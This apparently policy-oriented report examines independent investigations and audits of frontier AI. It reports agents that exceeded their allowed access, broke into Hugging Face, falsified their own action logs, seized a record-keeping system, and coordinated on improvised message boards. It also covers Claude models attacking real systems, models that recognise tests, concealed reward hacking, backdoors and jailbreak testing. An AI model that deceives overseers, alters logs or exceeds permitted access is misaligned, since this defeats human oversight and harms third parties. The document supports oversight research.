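Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days at its offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, so they had six days in all. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

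The agreement limited the researchers to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed. The researchers could not investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate.

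OpenAI also set the date range, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. This range excluded the message boards that agents had improvised during training in May and the agents' intrusion into more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

For the first two visits, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They noted that this set was incomplete. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped, and together they contained about 1,300 transcripts. On the third visit, the researchers corrected some basic misunderstandings. For example, they had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project, but it was an agent's name and usually referred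 to an agent that had coordinated much of the work.

The researchers interviewed nine OpenAI staff and could request more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the research model, which ran about 95 percent of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either.

Three people could not read all this material in six days. Semafor compared the transcripts to about 10,000 novels. The researchers had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Its accounts were sometimes too charitable to the agents, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the action.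 The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out.

The agents had falsified records of actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts. An export would have included the false entries. Ghanem and Al-Bander's assumption that a misbehaving agent cannot secretly alter the provider's logs looks less safe after this incident. The researchers found small, obvious false entries but acknowledged that they might have missed subtler ones.

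The outside investigators used a second record to check whether the transcripts were complete. OpenAI had given them a copy of the message board, which came from a different system. They picked 100 messages at random, looked in the transcripts for the action that had produced each one, and estimated from this that the transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. But the copy was not fully secure either, because by 19 July, the day before OpenAI made it, agents had gained control of the system that held the messages.

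### Was the investigation independent?

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the researchers' private report to the company had more than a hundred. The researchers paraphrased some of the others. They stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

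Wijk and colleagues thought the access was valuable and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts during its own inquiry, and its staff answered questions openly.

Critics replied that no other industry would call such a report independent. OpenAI had chosen the period, agreed on the questions and controlled what the researchers could publish, and it could decline to invite them next time. One critic wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the US.

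The researchers conceded part of this. They wrote that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

The critics have a stronger case against the choice of questions the report covers than against its answers. The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and it states its gaps openly. But it offers no evidence about whether OpenAI has fixed the cause, which is what other companies that might be attacked would most like to know.

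OpenAI's report covers more of the incident, but the outside researchers did not see it before publication and had no mandate to check it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that the report omits the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents and is less technical than Hugging Face's account of the attack.

### What METR had asked for, and what Anthropic agreed to

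The day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a list of what such an investigation needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The investigation at OpenAI was the narrower kind.

METR has since signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic, after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents during hacking tests. A misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet. The table compares both sets of terms with METR's list.

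| What METR asked for | OpenAI investigation | Anthropic inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only | Not specified in Anthropic's announcement |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, with some activity missing | Transcripts from inside and outside the incident period |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Staff may share confidential information |
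| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed questions | Not specified |
| Retraining without parts of the data, to find the cause (for the most thorough inquiries) | Outside the agreed questions | Not specified |
| Weeks or months | Six days | Eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend |

Having to hand over records to METR led Anthropic to find a fourth incident before METR had begun reading them. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts. Its staff came across that set in August while collecting material for METR, and it contained an incident from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents by November 2026.

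Anthropic's analysis also shows why investigators want to run the model. In July the company said Claude seemed to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated, as it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning. Staff later restarted Claude Mythos 5 from several points in its transcript and gave it clearer evidence that the systems were real. It generally carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now considers the model's reasoning biased and says it should not have relied so heavily on the model's account of its beliefs. An outsider with only the transcript could easily have made the same mistake. The researchers at OpenAI had no way to run this test on the main model.

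Better access for investigators doesn't always mean that the public learns more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's for its regular risk assessments. In the resulting report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes older terms under which Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions to that review.

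### What each kind of mandate would have changed

A right for customers to export their data would not have helped, because the agents were working on OpenAI's internal tests. Senator Warner's bill would not have helped either, because the agents had no user to receive their records. The only customer involved was OpenAI. Forlini reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its data were affected, before it knew that its own agents were responsible.

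A duty to retain records would have helped only a little, because OpenAI still had most of the transcripts. The missing parts were mostly due to resets of the agents' test computers and transcripts that ended early, and a ban on deletion would not have restored them. A rule requiring each action to be copied immediately to storage the agents could not access might have preserved more, and would have made the message board a more reliable second record.

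How long a company keeps its logs matters more in Anthropic's case. The fourth incident took place in January and came to light in August. Anthropic might never have found it if it had deleted its test transcripts after six months, the EU AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems.

A duty to preserve the model itself would also help investigators. OpenAI had good reason to lock away a model that had just helped break into another company. But if the law required OpenAI to keep a working copy in a properly isolated environment and gave investigators the right to use it, they could test how the model behaved when its instructions changed.

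A common format would mainly have saved time. The transcripts showed roughly when each run started and ended, but not when the agent took each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. On their second visit, the researchers worked out a way to estimate them and checked it against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. They had only six days at OpenAI and could have used that effort elsewhere. A format with a time and an agent identifier for every action would have made this estimation unnecessary and made it easier to match OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's. It would have done little to reduce the amount of text.

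Hugging Face's own logs were more useful than any export right would have been. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its AI-assisted monitoring first detected the attack. The company reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions, The Decoder reports, and disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI had noticed anything. The logs also helped the outside researchers, whose transcripts matched Hugging Face's account of when the agents lost access.

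But Hugging Face could not tell from its logs whose agents they were. Willison, a software developer, quotes its statement that it did not know which model was behind the attack. A legal duty on AI providers to search their records when a victim reports an attack by AI agents might have identified OpenAI sooner, but only by five days at most, and after the attack was over. Hugging Face also reported that the safety restrictions on commercial AI models had blocked its first attempts to analyse the attack. The researchers at OpenAI had the same problem until the company lifted the restrictions for them. Victims have no such arrangement, so a mandate could usefully require providers to lift the restrictions for verified investigators.

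A legal right of access for investigators would have made the biggest difference. They could have followed the agents' behaviour back to May and forward past 13 July, chosen their own transcripts from the start, and asked whether the fixes would work. They would also have had less reason to worry about whether they would be invited back. Redaction would still be necessary, since details of a break-in can help other attackers and details of training can help competitors. But someone other than the provider could settle disputes over redaction, as national regulators do when platforms object to researchers' requests under the Digital Services Act.

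Even with unlimited access, three people would have needed AI to read the transcripts, so a law granting such a right would also have to provide for staff and time. The right might make employees more guarded, because a company facing a compulsory investigation is likely to involve its lawyers. To address this, Anthropic's agreement expressly permits staff to share confidential information, and a law could do the same.

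Investigators also need to hear about an incident before they can use their right. OpenAI's staff had warnings well before the break-in. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that it need not stop. On 5 July they found that somebody had taken over an internal system. They shut that system down, but testing resumed on 7 July. If the law had required a report to a regulator within three days of the second discovery, the report would have been due on 8 July, the day the agents reached the internet. A regulator would probably not have acted in time to stop them. However, OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and having to write the report might have made them look more closely.

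## Would shared evaluation data let others check a provider's safety claims?

The outside investigators at OpenAI read transcripts after something had gone wrong. Before a release, most public evidence about a model's safety comes from the provider's own tests, which it summarises in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. If providers had to share their evaluation data, others could recompute the scores and catch grading mistakes. But they couldn't tell which tests the provider had left out, or repeat a test without access to the model.

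### What lies behind a score

The claims agent's advertised accuracy of 97 percent depends on both the test items, which are the test claims and their correct answers, and how the test is run. The prompt contains the agent's instructions for each claim, and the tool set-up determines which databases it can search. The sampling settings include how much randomness the model uses and how many attempts it gets. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, marks the answers, and an exclusion rule determines which runs count.

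Suppose the test has 1,000 claims. The agent finishes 900 and crashes on the other 100. It reaches the right decision on 873 but cites the wrong policy clause for 45 of those.

| What counts as correct | Score without the crashes | Score with crashes as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 97.0% | 87.3% |
| Right decision and right clause | 92.0% | 82.8% |

All four scores are defensible. A crash caused by a server fault is not evidence about the agent's judgment, but an agent that fails on one claim in ten is of little use to an insurer.

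The number of attempts can matter even more. A model that solves a hacking task in 20 percent of independent attempts has a 93 percent chance of solving it at least once in twelve. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) found that one provider reported success within twelve attempts for hacking tasks, but often reported single-attempt results for tests of self-improvement. Counting any success in twelve is the more cautious way to assess what a model could do, but a reader who compares the two kinds of score will be misled.

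Published results vary in similar ways. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with one set of evaluation software and 48.8 with another. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, attribute the gap to differences in prompts and in how the answer was extracted. They also re-graded existing outputs from several benchmarks without rerunning the models. On τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools, changing the grader moved scores by up to 16.9 percentage points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On two simpler tests, of coding and science questions, scores moved by one point or less. Access to the underlying data is therefore most important for checking agents' scores.

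Few testers disclose how many runs they exclude from a score. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular software repositories for testing and training AI models and found none that showed the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. In one comparison of two coding agents built on the same version of GPT-4o, one agent submitted no answer for 50 of 500 tasks and the other for 4. The agents' scores differed by 15.6 points when missing answers counted as failures and by 13.3 points when they were left out.

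### Two formats for sharing results

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, maintains Inspect, an open-source tool for running evaluations. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log for every test, including tests that fail. The log holds the model's name, the settings, any errors, and each item's input, answer, correct answer and score. A single command saves the settings to a file that another tester can use to repeat the test.

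If someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old value, the editor's name and the reason. However, the tester holds the file and can rewrite it, so an Inspect log is no more trustworthy than an agent's log that its operator controls. By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model and for failed calls. A mandate could require testers to keep the raw request and response for every call.

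The EvalEval coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, has a more general format that can hold results from Inspect and other tools. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the format's schema, an agreed list of fields. The fields record who ran the test, whether they were the model's developer or an independent party, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. A companion file can hold every prompt and answer, including an agent's tool calls, but it is optional.

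By May 2026 the coalition's public database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how contributors can display their results on a model's Hugging Face page. Developers at Drupal, a web publishing project, have proposed basing their own test results on the schema. Inspect's logs also work with outside analysis software, such as Transluce's Docent. Transluce's *Inspect* explains how to import the logs directly into Docent.

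The schema accepts incomplete records, so the database can include old results, but many records lack important details. For 98 percent of results, the database doesn't show which service ran the model. Averaged across the 31 source formats, only 23 percent of results include the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. If a law required providers to use this schema without making more of its fields compulsory, they could produce valid files that nobody could use to repeat a test.

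### What reanalysis has uncovered

Item-level data can show that a test measures the wrong thing. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers to over 160,000 test items. One of its tests is meant to measure simple deduction, with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf fears. The test's 1,000 items fell into three groups that closely matched their correct answers: one for "sheep", one for "wolf", and one mostly for "mouse" and "cat". Models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name. The archive also includes MMLU questions on which some of the best models overall did worse than weaker ones, which can indicate an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key.

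Masters and colleagues found a more direct safety problem in the published results of GAP, a test of whether agents refuse harmful requests. Of 4,855 responses with safe text, 1,002 (20.6 percent) included a forbidden tool call. In 997 of those, the agent refused the request in its text but made the call anyway. If a provider had scored only the text, its system card would have counted these responses as safe.

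Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public evaluation project, and compared the answers one by one with the official records. For one test, the official answers from the model Pythia were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers. For another, the two runs had used different examples despite following the same recipe. The shared format made these mismatches visible, but their cause was not always clear because the official records lacked details of how the testers had run the models.

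Nearly all of this evidence comes from public research benchmarks. Providers' own safety tests may contain more or fewer mistakes than these benchmarks, but outsiders seldom have the item-level data to check.

### When outsiders tested a provider's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, both found that models trained to reason before answering resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) better than general chat models.

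In one jailbreak test, OpenAI (2025) gave models 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, and used an AI grader to mark the answers. The Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models, but staff who read a large selection of the apparent failures concluded that grading errors explained most of the difference. For example, when a landlord asked how to turn away families and disabled people without saying so, Claude Opus 4 instead explained lawful ways to screen tenants, and the grader marked this as a failure. OpenAI's report gives scores and selected examples, so readers can see how the grader went wrong but can't recalculate the gap.

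OpenAI warned against close comparisons between the companies' models. In another test, OpenAI tried prompts on Claude that people had found by attacking OpenAI's own models, which could miss weaknesses that only Claude has. Anthropic, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*, called the science of such tests "new and far from mature".

In the exchange, each company ran its own tests on the other's models, so each got a second opinion but neither checked the other's published scores. AISI's newer work also relied on its own tests and did not check published scores. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), AISI tested whether four models, including Claude Opus 4.1, would sabotage safety research while acting as research assistants in a simulated AI company.

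Outsiders have also reviewed providers' own reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage by the company's models to be very low but not negligible. Anthropic published METR's independent review alongside it in October 2025. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depended on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable through public APIs. Outsiders could not reproduce those results, even though Anthropic disclosed more about model comparisons and leaked test items than OpenAI and Google did in the cards Simula reviewed.

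Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem with Claude Mythos Preview in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and AISI tested the model independently. But Anthropic redacted key parts of the risk assessment, and outsiders could not reproduce its safety results.

### Leaked items, dangerous items and recognised tests

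Once test items are public, developers may train on them by accident or on purpose, and their models' later scores will then partly reflect memorization. OpenEval argues that a public list of items also helps developers remove them from training data and helps outsiders investigate suspicious scores. That works only if developers filter the items out. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately disclosed how much its training and test data overlapped.

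A safer arrangement combines the remedies that OpenEval accepts: secret held-out items, access for verified people, and publication after a fixed delay. An auditor could receive the claims agent's test items immediately, and the public could see them once the provider had replaced them. But by the time everyone can check the score, customers may have moved on to a newer model.

Some evaluation data should never become public. A test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may contain instructions useful to an attacker, and the model's best answers may be even more dangerous. But some omissions are harder to justify. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that providers' reports were weak on examples of test material and on elicitation, the methods testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Publishing elicitation details, such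 as the number of attempts or the kinds of tools allowed, would seldom help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for such tests.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for dangerous material in papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Authors would publish their evidence unless doing so created a material risk. If it did, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine the evidence, and the public would get a summary and the reasons for any redactions. If even confidential review were impossible, authors could still mention the result but could not use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release. Legislators could adopt that last rule for providers, who would then have a reason to find an acceptable reviewer.

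Models that recognise tests are a harder problem. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite, concluded that models can distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Keeping test items secret helps only partly, because a model may notice that a scenario is artificial without having seen it before. Souly and colleagues therefore also measured whether models could distinguish tests from real use. With full transcripts, an auditor could count the runs in which a model mentions being tested and recompute the score without them, but this would miss runs in which the model recognised the test and didn't mention it.

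### What a duty would add to a system card

With the evaluation data, the insurer's auditor could check how the 97 percent figure treated crashes, re-mark a sample of answers, and see whether the test included any burst-pipe claims. If it included none, the score would not measure the fault that mattered, even if it was calculated correctly. The auditor could do all this without running the model, which would also save money. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that reproducing the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without the more expensive agent tests.

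The auditor would still depend on the provider for a complete file. A provider could run a test five times and hand over only the best result. *nostalgebraist's shortform* raises a related problem with the system card for Claude 4. Anthropic ran the same tests on many snapshots of the model during training and used the results to guide further training. If Anthropic stopped training once enough tests passed, which nostalgebraist infers and the card does not state, the released model would be almost guaranteed to pass. Its final score would be weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

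A useful duty to share evaluation data would cover a test's history as well as its final result: every model snapshot tested, the number of runs, and any change to the test items or the grader. Others could check the number of runs against the provider's billing or computing records. New tests run by someone other than the provider would be a better check on whether training had merely taught the model to pass, but they require access to the model.

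### Would providers test less?

A provider that had to hand over every result might avoid tests that could embarrass it. The provider in Burnat and Davidson's model offers only the legal minimum of auditability for a similar reason, though the model does not include testing. An engineer who suspects that the claims agent misreads the gradual-damage exclusion might decide not to test for it because a regulator would read the result.

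Providers would still have to run some tests, because they need them to improve their models and customers want to see scores. But they would probably run fewer exploratory safety tests, or discuss a worrying result informally and never record it. Exploratory tests are the most likely to uncover a new problem, so the loss could be serious even if the total number of tests barely changed.

Limiting the duty to published claims would reduce this risk. A provider that advertised a score would have to support it with the data and the test's history. Early experiments could stay private unless they revealed a serious danger. The provider might then publish fewer scores, but customers and regulators would notice a missing score more easily than a missing experiment.

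A minimum set of compulsory tests would also help, because a provider could not avoid a bad result by skipping the test. Article 55 of the EU AI Act already requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardised protocols. No comparable list of required tests exists for an insurer's AI claims agent, so the insurer would have to write one into its contract and include a fair number of burst-pipe claims among the test cases.

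## How much access to a model does an auditor need, and can it be mandated?

The insurer's auditor can use the provider's evaluation data to find a grading mistake, but it needs access to the model to test new burst-pipe claims. Providers offer different levels of access and resist the deeper levels, which can expose trade secrets. The right level depends on what the auditor wants to know. An auditor can determine whether a model treats two groups of claimants alike by running many test cases, but it usually needs to examine the model's internals to catch a lie or a faked answer.

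### From the black box to the white box

With black-box access, an auditor sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights (the numbers set during training) or its internal activity. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes grey-box access, which falls between the two. An auditor with grey-box access might see log-probabilities, which show how likely each word was according to the model, or fine-tune the model on chosen examples to draw out abilities it doesn't normally show.

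Even black-box access varies in what it includes. Some evaluators get the model's raw reasoning, snapshots from different stages of training, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the ability to turn the safety filters on or off. An ordinary API account offers little of this, so an auditor who tests the claims agent through the insurer's account has much less access than those evaluators.

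The degree of access matters legally under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Providers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and signatories promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code refers to three standards (best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods) but does not specify how much access each requires. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level for each.

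| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
| Model access | Black-box, including raw reasoning and versions without refusals | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling controls and the filters' responses | Adds all internal activity, custom fine-tuning and direct access to the filters |
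| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests | Adds test methods and tool settings | Adds a breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | A minor update or a low-risk model | A large jump in ability | A release decision that depends on the result |

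This is their interpretation of the code, and they expect the levels to change. They consider Level 2 clearly within companies' reach, but companies have sometimes failed to provide even Level 1. For example, two outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. Nobody can try every possible input, so a black-box auditor has to guess where a model might fail. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers, can go undetected through thousands of ordinary tests. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure and look for suspicious patterns in its internal activity. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see training data, documentation and internal test results.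 To protect the model, the provider could keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors work through an interface or on its premises.

They explained what black-box tests can miss, but didn't measure how much each extra degree of access would help or check whether more test cases would be enough.

### What access, data and compute each buy

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors to test how much of each an audit needs. Each simulated auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, trained to answer one audit question about another model. The researchers varied how much of that model the probe could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and its size, which stood in for computing power. A model processes an input through a series of layers, and the probe's access ranged from the final answer to the inner layers.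 The researchers ran each combination of these settings 64 times.

| | Measuring unfairness | Detecting faked answers | Detecting lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | How differently does the model treat two groups on average? | Did the developer pass off the answer to another input as the real one? | Did the model lie in its reply? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B |
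| Range of access | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
| Range of data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 parameters | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |
| Measure of success | Average error of the estimate | AUROC | AUROC |

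AUROC is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

**Unfairness.** The fairness gap is

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|.

If the claims agent refused 30 percent of claims from one district and 20 percent from another, the gap would be 0.10. Goyal and colleagues trained each classifier on a separate artificial dataset, so that some would tend to have a large gap and others a small one.

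A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, and with 100 queries a large probe was quite accurate from the predictions alone. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from those outputs. With enough trial claims, a consumer group could check the claims agent for this kind of bias without seeing its internals.

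In the faked-answers scenario, the developer received a query but returned the model's response to a different input. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers chose the closest input that produced the opposite prediction with similar confidence. A probe that saw only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped.

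Those gains add up to an average of only about 0.69 with every layer open, although that average includes probes with very little data. The simulated developer also returned real internal activity, but from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues note that to catch a developer that faked the internal activity as well, an auditor would need a more sophisticated probe and consistency checks across many samples.

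In the lying task, the models received a statement and had to say whether it was true. An instruction told them either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie only if the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

Nearly all the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. A probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

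| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The figure of 0.73 follows from the reported gain of about 0.17 from the extra transcripts. Thirty times as much data therefore recovered most, but not all, of what the probe lost without access to the hidden layers. Results from the reply text alone also varied by model, with probes scoring 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. On Mistral, enough data could replace access to the hidden layers. A rule based on tests of one model could easily set the wrong level of access for another.

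These probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model lied by changing its answer under pressure from a harmful request, probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often made this worse, probably because the probes learned details of one kind of lie. An auditor with access to every layer could therefore report high confidence in a detector that misses the lies that matter.

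### When one resource can replace another

Goyal and colleagues conclude that regulators should specify access, data and compute together for each kind of audit. If a provider refuses to open its model for a bias audit, an auditor could accept a larger query allowance instead. A larger allowance would not help an auditor who suspects that the provider is swapping answers, because predictions alone did not help detect swapping, however many the auditor had.

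Charnock and colleagues are more sceptical of such trades, arguing that some weaknesses, including backdoors, are very hard to find from outside even with the full training data. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a bias audit measures an average over many outputs, while a backdoor may affect one input in a million. Goyal and colleagues didn't test for backdoors, and their probes didn't use model weights, model training data or fine-tuning access. They also trained their probes on labelled examples, which an auditor may not have for a new model.

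The lie-detection result shows a gap in the proposed access levels. Level 2 includes log-probabilities but no hidden layers, so the layer that most helped detect lies is available only at Level 3, together with far more sensitive material. A provider could supply that one layer through an interface while keeping its weights on its own servers, and a mandate could require this without requiring the rest of Level 3.

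An earlier experiment came closer to a real investigation. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high ratings from an automated grader, even by exploiting the grader's mistakes, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for anything worrying without knowing what the researchers had done. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all of them found the hidden objective. The fourth had only API access and did not find it.

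The result supports deeper access for open-ended investigations, in which the auditor doesn't know what to look for. But four teams are a small sample, and the unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. If the training data mattered more, a provider could have given that team much of what it needed without sharing the weights.

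### Models that nobody outside has used

Even an auditor with excellent access can arrive too late. External testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, points out that these pre-release tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. A company's staff may use a model long before the public does, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and security. A model may also behave well because it recognises the test.

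METR therefore assesses companies as well as individual models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR used tests of models that the participating companies had shared, and other information they provided, to assess whether AI agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to keep running without human knowledge or permission. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company has a release coming up.

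Since autumn 2026, some evaluators have worked inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments that cover at least how a company monitors its agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models pursue the intended goals. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight* (Linford, 2026) reports that the METR team at Anthropic has six members and that the company cannot veto what they publish.

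Anthropic can still make redactions. Under the risk assessment approach METR published on 14 October 2026, METR may disclose that a company redacted material and whether any finding depends significantly on it. Readers can then at least tell which conclusions rest on evidence that outsiders cannot check.

Access to non-public information has already led to a published disagreement between reviewers and a developer. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers saw a private version of the company's report and extensive other non-public data. They agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. For the October review of another part of the same report, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only Anthropic's internal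 report.

### What the EU can open

The European Commission can compel access to a general-purpose model. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand the provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, evaluate the model. The Commission can require access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". That wording is broad enough to cover internal activity, although a provider might dispute whether a particular request is appropriate.

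The Commission may also appoint independent experts to run the evaluation, so the provider doesn't choose its own examiner. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These enforcement powers began in August 2026. Linford's newsletter reported in mid-October that the EU had opened its first inquiry under the Act, into OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission has had little time to use its powers, so nobody yet knows how deeply its experts will examine models.

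Their main weakness for independent oversight is the limits on publication. The Act requires everyone who helps apply it to protect confidential information, including trade secrets, and it doesn't give the appointed experts a right to publish their own report. Customers and researchers also can't use Article 92 to run tests themselves. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so a purely experimental model, like the main one in the Hugging Face incident, is probably out of reach.

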